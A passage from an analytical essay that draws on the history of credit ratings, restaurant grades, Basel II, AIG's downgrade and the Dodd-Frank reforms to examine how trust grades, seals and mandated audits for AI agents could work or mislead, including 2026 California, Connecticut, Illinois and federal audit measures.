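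In a study that Mandel quotes, yields on mortgage tranches rated below AAA predicted later losses if only one agency had rated the tranche, but not if several had. Buyers may have distrusted a single rating and been less wary when there was more than one. Mandel takes this as evidence that the market partly corrects biased ratings, and he cites a 2019 study in which investors demanded higher yields for bonds with inflated ratings. But this correction seems to have been missing among AAA securities, which made up most of a typical deal.

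A rater of AI agents should probably be most careful with its top grade. A company will probably run its own tests on an agent rated C or choose another, but it may connect an agent rated A to its bank account the same day.

### Restaurant grades and AI seals

Bond investors are mostly professionals, so researchers have turned to restaurants for evidence on the general public. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores then rose, customers became more sensitive to differences in hygiene, and hospitalizations for foodborne illness fell by an estimated 20%. That estimate made the cards a standard example of how a simple grade can protect people.

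Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected more data on hospitalizations and reported illnesses, improved the method and found that the evidence did not support that estimate. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began, so illness there would have fallen afterward with or without the cards.

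Jin and Leslie's other two findings, that inspection scores rose and that customers responded to grades, are less impressive without the first. Scores can rise because kitchens get cleaner, or because inspectors become more generous once grades are posted in restaurant windows. And customers who respond to a grade benefit only if it reflects a real difference. Daniel Ho's *Fudging the Nudge*, a 2012 study of restaurant grading in several American cities, had already raised doubts about whether grades do. In New York, a restaurant's score at one inspection poorly predicted its score at the next. Kitchens do change between inspections, but diners use the posted grade to judge how clean a kitchen is now.

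Leslie did not think the lesson applied everywhere. He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that a report card for health insurers would mean different things to different people, since some want the cheapest plan and others the best care. Insurers might also adapt to the criteria even if the criteria were not ideal. An AI agent is more like a health insurer than a kitchen. Almost every diner wants to avoid food poisoning, but one company may want an agent that never acts without permission and another one that rarely interrupts.

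Research on certification labels for AI has so far shown more about how they affect trust than about how they affect choices. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, a 2023 survey by Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues, found that a label increased people's trust in an AI system and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. But a survey of attitudes cannot show whether the label would help people pick the better of two systems.

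A seal can make people more willing to use an agent without helping them choose a safer one, and that can be harmful. Suppose 60 of 100 buyers would use an agent without a seal and 80 would use it with one. If careless vendors get the seal as easily as careful ones, 20 more buyers will use any agent that has it, good or bad. TRUSTe's privacy seal was worse because untrustworthy sites were more likely to have it. A better experiment would offer people several agents with known failure rates, show the seal to half of the participants, and count how many in each half chose a safer agent. It should also put the seal on an agent that doesn't deserve it, to see how many people are fooled.

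### When raters disagree

Looking at several grades can keep a buyer from being misled by one, but only if the raters are measuring the same thing. Investors have met this problem with ESG ratings, which grade companies on their environmental, social and governance record. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon found that ESG raters often disagreed about the same company, whereas credit rating agencies nearly always agreed.

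They traced the disagreement to three sources. Raters covered different topics, used different indicators for the same topic, and gave the topics different weights. The choice of indicators mattered most, and the weights mattered least. For example, one rater might judge a company's treatment of its workers by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits, and the company could do well on one and badly on the other.

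Existing grades for AI agents differ in all three ways. For example, RiskRubric tests security by sending the agent prompts, Adversa assesses it by reading documents, and HCS-25 has no security test. An agent could therefore get a good grade from one and a bad grade from another even if both were graded correctly. A buyer who averaged the RiskRubric and Adversa grades would get a number that described neither the agent's behavior nor its documents.

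Credit rating agencies all try to predict default, so when they rate the same borrower differently, a reader at least knows that they disagree about that risk. Trust grades for AI agents may measure different things, and a reader has to check this before interpreting a difference between two grades.

### What 200 clean tests prove

Suppose two raters do agree on what counts as a failure, and one of them sees none in 200 tests of an agent. The result supports a much weaker claim than "the agent doesn't fail," which is what a buyer may conclude.

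If the agent's true failure rate is p, and the tests are independent, the chance of getting n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with 200 clean tests, set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

At 95% confidence, the agent could still fail in up to 1.5% of similar tasks, or 150 in 10,000. For larger numbers of clean tests, dividing 3 by the number of tests closely approximates the upper limit on the failure rate.

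| Clean independent tests | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures in 10,000 similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 150 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests with no failures. If one test fails, it takes about 47,000 in total.

The first row matters because tests are often not independent. The first version of RiskRubric sent each model a little over 200 adversarial prompts. If 200 prompts were ten attacks in 20 slightly different wordings each, and a model that resisted one wording resisted them all, they would amount to only about ten independent tests. The word "similar" also limits the result, so 200 clean tests on short English emails are weak evidence about long contracts in German.

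Fine distinctions between agents take even more testing to establish. S&P's one-year default rates for A and BBB companies are 0.05% and 0.14%. If two agents failed at those rates per task, a rater would need to test each of them about 18,000 times to have an 80% chance of telling them apart at the usual 95% confidence level. S&P can tell the two grades apart because it has followed thousands of companies for more than four decades. A rater that has run a few hundred tests may be able to separate good agents from terrible ones, but it has no basis for a scale with pluses and minuses.

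A percentage also means something different for an agent, because a default rate covers a year and an agent's failure rate can cover a single task. A company with a 0.14% chance of default in a year is investment grade, but an agent that does 50 tasks a day with the same chance of failure on each would fail about once every two weeks.

### What a grade has to state

Readers make each of these mistakes because they have to guess something the rater already knows. A rater could prevent many of them by printing five facts beside the letter. The example below is for a hypothetical agent that pays invoices.

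| What the grade states | Example | What a reader might otherwise assume |
|---|---|---|
| The failure it covers | Paying the wrong amount or the wrong recipient | The agent also keeps data private |
| Tasks and permissions | Invoices in English, up to $500 each | The grade applies to a $50,000 payment |
| Version | Release 4.2, with its base model and settings named | The grade still applies after an update |
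| Uncertainty | 2 failures in 3,000 independent tests, so a true rate of up to about 0.21% | The agent almost never fails |
| Expiry date | March 1, 2027, or the next change of model, if sooner | The grade is permanent |

At the highest failure rate not ruled out, a business that pays 10,000 such invoices a year should expect about 21 wrong payments. Since none can exceed $500, they would total at most $10,500, which the business can compare with the cost of having a person check the invoices. It could not do this calculation from a letter grade alone, or from the failure rate without the limit on each payment.

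But few people will read five facts when they can read one letter. Australia deals with this problem in bond markets by restricting who sees the letter. Sheridan explains that credit ratings there are classed as a product for wholesale investors, so a broker may not show retail clients the rating of a particular investment. The same rule would be strange for AI agents, because small businesses and consumers are the buyers least able to test an agent themselves. A more practical solution is to include the task in the grade's name, such as "A for invoices up to $500", and to put the other facts in a form that purchasing software can check.

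The rater should also base the letter on the highest failure rate it has not ruled out, instead of the rate it observed. If an A requires a rate below 0.1%, the agent in the example would get an A based on its observed rate of 0.07%, but its true rate could be twice the limit, so it should get a B. Under this rule a vendor could not earn an A by getting lucky in a few tests, and a careful vendor would have a reason to pay for more. But the rater would have to fix the number of tests in advance, or a vendor could keep asking for more and stop as soon as the total looked good.

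## What happens when laws and software rely on a rating

A bank examiner or a program that follows a fixed rule cannot ignore a letter grade the way other people can. US regulators began writing bond ratings into such rules in the 1930s. By 2007 ratings determined what many institutions could own and how much capital (owners' money that absorbs losses) they needed. Courts, governments and software are starting to rely on assessments of AI, although so far in weaker ways.

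### From rating manuals to Basel II

Regulators meant the first rules to protect depositors. In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, let those banks value bonds rated BBB or better at the price they had paid, but required them to value lower-rated bonds at market prices, which were collapsing. In 1936, as White recounts, bank regulators prohibited banks from buying speculative securities and used "recognized rating manuals" to define which securities were speculative. Only a few firms published such manuals. State insurance regulators later used ratings to set insurers' capital requirements, and pension regulators began using ratings in the 1970s.

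In 1975, the SEC similarly tied brokers' capital requirements to ratings. Brokers had to hold a cushion against falls in the value of their securities, but the cushion could be smaller for highly rated bonds. Because anyone could have founded an agency and sold AAA grades, the SEC created a category of approved agencies, called nationally recognized statistical rating organizations (NRSROs), and immediately put Moody's, S&P and Fitch in it. Other regulators adopted the category for their own rules.

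The category kept out bogus raters, but it also protected the existing ones. According to White, the SEC admitted only four more firms in the next 25 years, and mergers had reduced the total to the original three by the end of 2000. Sangiorgi and Spatt warn in *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies* (2017) that regulators' reliance on ratings can discourage both competition and innovation, because it imposes the same standards on every agency and product.

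Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital published in 2004, extended the practice to many other countries. In its simplest version, a bank multiplied each asset by a risk weight that depended on the asset's rating, and held capital equal to 8% of the result. The table shows the capital a bank needed for every $100 of assets.

| Rating | Company debt | Tranche of a loan pool |
|---|---|---|
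| AAA or AA | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| A | $4 | $4 |
| BBB | $8 | $8 |
| BB | $8 | $28 |
| B or lower | $12 | $100 |
| No rating | $8 | Usually $100 |

American regulators had adopted a comparable scale for mortgage securities in 2001. A bank with $100 of ordinary home loans needed $4 of capital. If it sold the loans and bought AAA securities backed by similar loans, it needed only $1.60, although the homeowners were no more likely to pay. Under Basel II, a loan to a company rated B required more capital than a loan to an unrated company, so a company that expected a B had a reason not to seek a rating.

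### Paying for information or for permission

Partnoy argues that issuers pay mainly for a "regulatory license", not for information. This claim is difficult to test on Moody's or S&P because the same rating informed investors and satisfied regulatory requirements.

Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, found a way to separate a rating's regulatory effect from the information it gives investors. In February 2003 the SEC recognized a fourth agency, the Canadian firm Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS). DBRS was already rating companies that borrowed in the US, and investors could already read its opinions. Recognition made those opinions count under the rules.

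Borrowing costs then shifted to reflect the DBRS ratings. When DBRS rated a company one notch higher than the other agencies, the company's cost of debt fell by about 0.4 percentage points, or $400,000 a year on $100 million of bonds. Most of the effect came from companies that DBRS rated more favorably than its competitors, and it was larger near the line between investment grade and junk, where the rules mattered most.

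The result fits Partnoy's account better than the explanation that recognition convinced investors DBRS was competent. Recognition may have convinced some of them, but that should have made its unfavorable ratings more influential as well as its favorable ones. The result means that official approval was valuable even when it came with no new information, though the ratings themselves may still have been informative.

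### Why a rater might stop looking

If a rater's approval is valuable enough, the rater may no longer need to investigate what it rates. *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) models an agency that has to spend money to learn which issuers are good, under rules that give every highly rated bond an extra advantage with regulated buyers. Once that advantage is large enough in the model, the agency stops collecting information and gives high ratings to good and bad issuers alike.

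A simplified calculation shows where the switch happens. Suppose 60 of 100 issuers are good, and it costs $1 to examine each issuer. An honest high rating is worth $5 to a good issuer because it sets that issuer apart from the bad ones. Any high rating, honest or not, is worth a further b because of the rules. If the agency can charge issuers the full value and investors will buy the bonds either way, its profits are

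Examining every issuer: 60 × (5 + b) − 100 = 200 + 60b

Giving every issuer a high rating unexamined: 100b

The agency earns more by skipping the examination once b is above $5. If an examination costs $2, that threshold falls to $2.50. As b rises, products that are expensive to examine therefore lose their honest ratings first, and AI agents are expensive to examine.

Investors in the full model know the ratings are uninformative, but they still want bonds that satisfy the rules. A rater's concern for its reputation restrains it much less in this situation, because its customers don't rely on its ratings being accurate.

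Opp and colleagues find that, in their model, a rule that gives high grades a smaller advantage can make ratings more or less informative, depending on the issuers and the product. Such a rule always increases the number of highly rated securities.

### How a downgrade emptied AIG's accounts

Rules and contracts that reward a high rating also penalize losing it. In a cliff effect, a small change in a rating causes a large and sudden change in what the rated company has to pay or is allowed to do. In the Basel II table, for example, the step from BBB to BB raised the capital needed for a tranche from $8 to $28.

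The insurer AIG, which sold protection on CDOs, shows how much damage a cliff effect can do. Its rating was so high that buyers initially asked for little or no collateral (cash or securities pledged as a guarantee). The contracts entitled them to more if the CDOs lost value or if the agencies downgraded AIG.

On September 15, 2008, Moody's, S&P and Fitch each downgraded AIG by two or three notches. Its ratings were still in the A range, well above junk, but the downgrades allowed its trading partners to demand more than $10 billion in additional collateral. AIG was already short of cash and could not borrow enough. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

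The agencies had good reason to downgrade AIG, which had lost a great deal of money, but the downgrades also weakened it. Sangiorgi and Spatt call this a feedback effect, because a rating that influences a company's costs or contracts affects the company's value as well as reflecting it. An agency rating a struggling company must then choose between an accurate downgrade, which can push the company into default, and a delay, which leaves investors with a grade the agency no longer believes.

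Agencies seem to respond by waiting to downgrade, as they did with the borrowers that Herpfer and Maturana studied. The energy company Enron, which also had contracts that depended on its rating, kept its investment grade until a few days before it went bankrupt in December 2001. Such triggers are meant to protect creditors early, but they can delay the warning and make the eventual fall steeper.

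### Software that acts on an agent's score

A program that checks a trust score before letting an agent act would work much like the triggers in AIG's contracts. Suppose a payments platform lets any agent with a score of 80 or more spend up to $10,000 without human approval, and blocks agents with lower scores. An agent with a score of 79 would be unable to do its job, even though a human reader would see almost no difference between 79 and 80.

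A threshold also makes ratings shopping more profitable. If an agent's true score is 78 and a rater's errors have a standard deviation of 4 points, the agent has a 31% chance of scoring 80 or more on one test. A vendor that can try three independent raters has a 67% chance of getting at least one such score. The two extra points would matter little to a buyer who compared agents without a cutoff, but they are worth a lot to a vendor whose agent needs a score of 80 to make payments.

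Many agents could also lose their authority at once. If someone discovers a flaw in a popular base model and every agent built on it loses five points, all those that scored from 80 to just under 85 fall below the threshold. Some scoring formulas can also cause sudden drops in score, as AgentAudit's does with its cap.

The drop could then lead to further drops, because HCS-25 counts an agent's marketplace success rate toward its score. An agent that loses its permission to pay halfway through a set of orders would fail to complete them, which would lower its score again. AIG had a day to find a lender, but a lower agent score would take effect in less than a minute under the limit that Hood's draft protocol recommends on the age of scores used for purchases.

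AIG's trading partners took cash that it needed to survive, whereas blocking an agent does not make its code any worse. If attackers are already using a flaw in the agent, its customers need it to be stopped suddenly. A sudden stop is a problem when software triggers it because of a small or accidental change in an average.

A platform could avoid much of this by raising the spending limit gradually with the score. If the limit were $500 for each point above 60, an agent with a score of 80 could spend $10,000 and one with 79 could spend $9,500. The vendor would have less reason to shop for one more point, and a small error by the rater would do little harm. The platform could still block an agent completely when a rater reported a specific, serious flaw, instead of waiting for the flaw to lower the average.

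### The legal weight of an AI assessment

American lawmakers have so far given AI assessments much less force than bank regulators gave bond ratings. Most of their measures also concern companies that develop advanced models, not the agents that other businesses build from those models.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Is an assessment compulsory? | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Law, with criteria for verifiers due by January 2028 | No | An audit is relevant evidence in a suit over harm |
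| Connecticut's pilot program | Enacted, and planned to run until 2030 | No | Verification is evidence in some private suits |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law, with audits from January 2028 | Yes, for large frontier developers | The developer must publish a redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed in Congress | Yes, for large frontier developers | A warning may lead to an emergency order |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No, but six companies have agreed to hire auditors | None |

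California's SB 813 could apply to an agent because it covers AI systems as well as models. Its drafts gave certification different degrees of legal weight. Suppose an agent that controls a building's heating lets the pipes freeze, and the owner sues the developer. Under an early draft, certification would have been an affirmative defense, so the developer could have defeated the claim by proving that its system was certified at the time. Under a later draft, certification would have created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the owner would have had to prove otherwise.

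The final version is much weaker. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the fact that an audit followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a judge or jury can weigh it with the other evidence. The clause does not specify which side the audit should help, so the building's owner could presumably point to a warning that the developer ignored.

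SB 813 passed without the liability shield Weil describes, although he reports that the bill failed. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that both houses passed an amended version on August 30, 2026, and that the governor approved it on September 9. CIO Dive reports that the governor also signed a companion bill that creates a public registry of AI auditors.

SB 813 lets companies operate without an audit. The state will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) that have shown they can assess AI risks, and it must publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. The audits defined in the law examine a company's internal controls for complying with state law. A developer could have excellent controls and still sell an agent that mishandles frozen pipes, so a court would have to ask what the auditor had examined.

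Connecticut's pilot ties the evidence more closely to the harm. In the version of the bill that the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) analyzed in April, the state could approve up to five IVOs, each for specific risks. A company could use its verification as evidence only in private suits over injury or property damage, not in state enforcement cases, and only if the IVO was approved to assess that harm. The company would lose this benefit if it had been reckless, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. A second Connecticut act also requires a pilot of this kind, according to UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026).

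These limits address one problem with bond ratings. A bank rule treated every AAA security the same, regardless of which risks the agency had examined. Under the Connecticut bill, a verification that covered only privacy would not help a developer whose system had injured someone.

### Audits that a developer cannot refuse

Illinois is the first state to require independent annual audits of the largest AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a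 first violation and $3 million for later ones.

An Illinois audit may hurt the developer more than it helps. The law firm Cooley warns its clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and that the findings could be used against them in court. Developers may therefore prefer a lenient auditor to limit what the report reveals, whereas banks wanted AAA ratings for what the ratings allowed them to do.

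The U.S. House of Representatives' proposed *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give private findings the most serious consequences. It would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to retain a licensed IVO, which would report at least every six months. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model.

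A suspension would suddenly and severely disrupt a company that depended on the model, but under the bill the Secretary would first have to decide that the risk was imminent, and a first order would last at most 45 days. AIG's contracts had no such review before a downgrade took effect. The IVO might still hesitate to report a danger because its report could shut down the company that had hired it, much as credit rating agencies hesitated over costly downgrades.

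The bill would also protect IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except in cases of willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Few firms might accept the work without some protection, since one mistake could bankrupt them. But the protection removes a reason to be careful. Sangiorgi and Spatt note that credit rating agencies also had legal protection, while financial auditors were liable for their mistakes. An IVO would still risk losing its license if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe.

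Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that members of both parties introduced the bill in July. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. If passed, it would probably displace the Illinois audits, because it bars states from imposing their own audit requirements on developers for catastrophic risks.

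The White House has obtained promises from AI companies without a law. In late September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*), so a company that missed the date would face embarrassment but no penalty. The companies set the deadline only four weeks in advance, which leaves little time to compare auditors or develop new tests.

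### How much weight is enough

Even a voluntary scheme can give a rater authority it has not earned. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, made this objection to SB 813 in an August 25 letter. It argued that a state designation conveys credibility "to customers, courts, and the public", while the bill set no minimum experience for IVOs and did not require anyone to validate their methods. The final law still leaves a state agency to write those standards.

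The Alliance also predicted that companies would buy audits defensively once courts could consider them. It wanted the law to bar people from using the lack of an audit to prove negligence. The final law includes a narrower protection, under which failing to follow a standard does not by itself make a company liable.

The Alliance's members have an interest in avoiding audits, and the Alliance would rather have companies assess their own systems. But the case of DBRS supports its main point, since official recognition immediately made that agency's ratings more valuable. The comparison is limited because the recognition of DBRS was backed by binding rules on what institutions could own, and California's designation has no similar backing yet.

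The argument for giving assessments some legal weight is that few companies may otherwise pay for them. Audits also benefit people who are not the vendor's customers, such as those whose data an agent handles, so a vendor that considers only its own sales will buy too few. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told CIO Dive that California's laws were a first step toward a system with "more required or expected audits".

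Suppose a thorough audit of an agent costs $200,000 and the trust it creates brings in $120,000 in extra sales. The vendor won't buy the audit. If the audit also reduces the vendor's expected legal costs by $100,000, the total benefit is $220,000 and the vendor will buy it. But if the legal benefit were $300,000, the vendor would buy the audit even if customers learned nothing from it. In this example, the law does the most good when the legal benefit is between $80,000 and $200,000, which is enough to make up the shortfall but not enough to pay for an audit that nobody trusts.

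Suppose another assessor charges $20,000, tests very little and offers a certificate that impresses no customers. If it brings the same $100,000 legal benefit, the vendor gains $80,000 by choosing it, compared with $20,000 from the thorough audit. A judge who asked what each assessor had tested could give the cheap certificate almost no weight, and the vendor would then have little reason to buy it. Software that checked only whether the agent had a certificate would accept either one.

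## What the Dodd-Frank reforms changed, and what they suggest for AI

Congress responded to the failed mortgage ratings with the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. The act changed how credit rating agencies had to handle conflicts of interest, when investors could sue them and how far federal rules could rely on their ratings. But issuers could still choose and pay their raters. California allowed the same arrangement for AI assessors in September 2026, so the results of Dodd-Frank give some idea of what the state's new laws can achieve.

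### Conflict rules and inspections

Section 932 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires each agency to report to the SEC every year on its internal controls, to disclose its methods and past accuracy, and to keep sales staff from influencing analysts. If an analyst leaves to work for a company whose debt they helped rate in the previous year, a "look-back" rule requires the agency to review that rating. Bush explains in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* that the rule targets analysts who inflate a grade in the hope of a well-paid job. The act also created an Office of Credit Ratings at the SEC to monitor the agencies, and it gave the SEC the power to suspend an agency's registration for one class of securities.

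Inspectors from the SEC's Office of Credit Ratings found many problems. Their 2015 report described weak controls on conflicts of interest at several agencies and senior analysts who still discussed fees with clients and took part in sales. According to Bush, the SEC's staff recommended improvements, but the findings led to no suspensions. Bradshaw reviewed the office's reports up to January 2020 and concluded that it neither deterred misconduct nor enforced the SEC's rules.

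The SEC punished S&P through an ordinary enforcement case. In January 2015 S&P agreed to stop rating a common type of commercial mortgage security for a year and to pay about $77 million to the SEC and two states. The SEC had accused it of quietly using looser criteria for some of these securities in 2011. The case shows that the memory of the crisis was not enough to keep an agency strict. It is not evidence that the SEC's detailed conflict rules failed, because the SEC did not finish writing them until 2014.

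A 2006 law also forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. SEC inspectors can check whether an agency followed its own procedures, but they cannot order it to replace a model that understates risk. A regulator of AI assessors with the same limit could confirm that an assessor kept its salespeople away from its testers without noticing that the tests were useless. The regulator would have to repeat some of the tests itself to find that out, as the engineers in Gujarat did with pollution readings.

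### Easier lawsuits and lower grades

Before 2010 the agencies usually defeated investors' lawsuits by arguing that ratings were opinions and therefore protected speech. Section 933 made these suits easier by requiring an investor to show only that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to conduct a reasonable investigation.

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the act, using data from 2006 to 2012. Other things being equal, the odds that a bond had a junk rating were 1.19 times as high after the act. Investors also reacted less to downgrades. The average fall in a bond's price after a downgrade shrank from 1.02% to 0.65%, and the average fall in the company's share price shrank from 2.46% to 1.25%.

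Dimitrov and colleagues attribute this to one-sided penalties. Investors may sue an agency that gave a high grade to a company that defaults, but nobody sues over a low grade for a company that survives. A cautious agency therefore lowers its grades regardless of what its analysts have found, and investors learn to discount them. The effects were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share, presumably because Moody's and S&P had more future income to protect there.

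Dimitrov and colleagues also report that the odds of a "false warning" rose by a factor of 1.84, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. They count any junk rating as a false warning if the bond does not default within a year. Fewer than 3% of companies rated B default that quickly, so most junk ratings are false warnings by this definition, even when the agency has judged the risk correctly.

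Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, reached a more favorable conclusion from 1,180 rating events between 2003 and 2014. They classified bonds as simple or complex based on whether the issuer was a financial company, how many lines of business it had and how many places it operated in. After the act, downgrades of simple bonds moved prices by 0.71 to 1.11 percentage points more than before the crisis, but the price response for complex bonds did not change significantly.

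The two studies probably differ in part because they start from different periods. Jankowitsch and colleagues compared the years after the act with the calmer years before the crisis, while Dimitrov and colleagues included the crisis in their "before" period. Jankowitsch and colleagues found that prices reacted most strongly to downgrades during the crisis. Dimitrov and colleagues' results held when they adjusted for the state of the economy, but that adjustment may not capture everything unusual about 2008. Neither study covers structured finance, where the worst failures occurred.

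The act may also have harmed companies that had done nothing wrong. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk and Corporate Finance* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that low-rated companies, for which another downgrade would be expensive, borrowed and invested less after the act than similar companies without ratings.

A law that let customers sue the assessor of a failed AI agent could have similar effects. Suppose 10 of 100 agents are unsafe. A careful assessor rejects nine of them and, by mistake, nine safe ones. An assessor afraid of lawsuits rejects all 10 unsafe agents and 40 safe ones.

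| | Careful assessor | Fearful assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Agents rejected | 18 | 50 |
| Share of rejected agents that are unsafe | 50% | 20% |
| Agents approved | 82 | 50 |
| Share of approved agents that are unsafe | 1.2% | 0% |

A buyer learns less from the fearful assessor's rejections but more from its approvals. Many buyers would accept that trade for an agent that controls a bank account, but for one that drafts emails, the assessor's caution would mostly keep useful products off the market. An assessor could reduce the problem by publishing how often the agents it marked down later worked well, so that excessive caution would also hurt its reputation.

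The agencies' largest payments did not depend on Section 933. The Justice Department sued S&P in 2013 under a 1989 law. S&P settled with the department and a group of states for $1.375 billion in February 2015, and Moody's settled a similar case for almost $864 million in January 2017. Together they paid roughly a third of what the three largest agencies had earned in 2007, about a decade after issuing the ratings. A penalty that comes so late is a weak deterrent for a startup that certifies AI agents, since the startup may have closed by then.

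### Raters that refused to be liable

Section 939G tried to make the agencies liable as experts for ratings that appeared in the documents companies file with the SEC when they sell securities. An expert is liable only if it consents to being named, and the agencies refused. An SEC rule required issuers of securities backed by pools of loans to include the ratings in those documents, so without the agencies' consent these issuers could not sell them. The market froze, as Dimitrov and colleagues recount, and the SEC suspended the requirement. Section 939G still applied to corporate bonds, but their issuers left the ratings out of the documents.

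The agencies won because they could refuse the liability and the market could not function without them. The FRONTIER Act's legal shield for verifiers would avoid a similar standoff over compulsory AI audits. Capping an assessor's liability at a multiple of its fee might also keep assessors in the market, and it would still make careless testing expensive for them.

### Taking ratings out of the rules

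Section 939A came closest to what Partnoy and White had recommended. It ordered federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their regulations and find other ways of judging risk. The agencies took years to do this, and made some of the changes only in 2013.

Dodd-Frank appears to have reduced the demand for ratings whose purpose was to satisfy regulations. *Regulatory Reform, Multiple Credit Ratings and the Quality of the Corporate Information Environment* (Huang, Svec and Wu, 2019) found that companies became less likely to seek a third rating, usually from Fitch. Issuers had less need for a third rating to break a tie once fewer rules depended on whether a bond was investment grade. Jankowitsch and colleagues found that ratings of simple bonds improved mainly where insurers and mutual funds, which still had to follow ratings, held little of the debt.

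Section 939A binds only federal agencies, and insurers are supervised by the states, so insurers kept using ratings. But in 2009 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' joint body, had already stopped using ratings to set capital requirements for mortgage securities. It hired an investment firm to estimate the losses on each security. The NAIC chose and paid the firm, which removed the issuer's influence over the assessment.

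The new system had a different weakness, which was that it required insurers to hold enough capital for expected losses, but not for worse ones. Suppose a security promises $100 and is equally likely to repay $90 or $50, so the expected repayment is $70. An insurer that already values it at $70 has no further expected loss, so the rules treat the security as almost riskless. But the insurer still has a 50% chance of losing another $20, and hardly any capital set aside for that loss.

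Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory reform and risk-taking*, calculated that by 2012 insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital for their mortgage securities, instead of the $19.36 billion the old rules would have required. Becker, Opp and Saidi (2022), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, found that insurers became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets, especially if the insurers were short of money. By 2015, mortgage securities made up 40% of the high-yield assets in insurers' bond portfolios, according to a 2020 draft by Becker and colleagues.

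Keeping a downgraded security can be reasonable, because forced sales can push prices down, as they did during the crisis. *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations* (Hanley and Nikolova, 2021) found that the reform made insurers less likely to sell distressed mortgage securities, but also let them buy more low-rated ones while holding much less capital.

Replacing a letter grade for AI agents with an estimated failure rate could repeat this mistake. An agent that causes $1 of harm in every task has the same expected cost per task as one that causes $1 million of harm in one task out of a million. A rule based only on expected cost would require the same reserves for both, although a small company could survive the $1 losses but not a $1 million loss.

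### Private ratings for insurers

State regulators still use ratings for most other bonds that insurers own, and the incentive to inflate those ratings has returned. Insurers have bought large amounts of private credit, meaning loans that investment firms make to companies outside the public bond market. Many of these loans have a private rating, which the agency shows to the borrower and the investors but does not publish. In 2021 the NAIC also replaced its six categories of bond risk with 20, so a single notch can now change how much capital an insurer needs.

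NAIC analysts found that a sample of private ratings averaged nearly three notches higher than their own assessments of the same investments. The NAIC later withdrew its report on the comparison for revision after an argument over how to interpret it. In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, warned that smaller agencies competing for this work could have commercial reasons to inflate their grades.

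The gap does not prove that the ratings were inflated, because the NAIC's analysts may have been too strict, or a small agency that specializes in private loans may understand those loans better. Only defaults can show which ratings were more accurate, and most of these loans have not yet been through a severe recession. In the meantime, outsiders cannot check the ratings because they cannot see them.

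Since January 2026 the NAIC's analysts have been able to challenge a rating that is at least three notches higher than their own assessment. This gives the regulator a second opinion that nobody with an interest in the loan has paid for, but a rating that is two notches too high can still go unchallenged.

Vendors of AI agents could use private grades in the same way, showing a certificate only to an insurer or a payments platform under a confidentiality agreement. Some secrecy is reasonable, since attackers could use a full report to find an agent's weaknesses. But if the grade itself is secret, rival raters can't dispute it and researchers can't compare it with the agent's later failures. A rater could publish the grade, the agent's version and the scope of the test, and keep the details of the attacks private.

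### Giving rival raters the data

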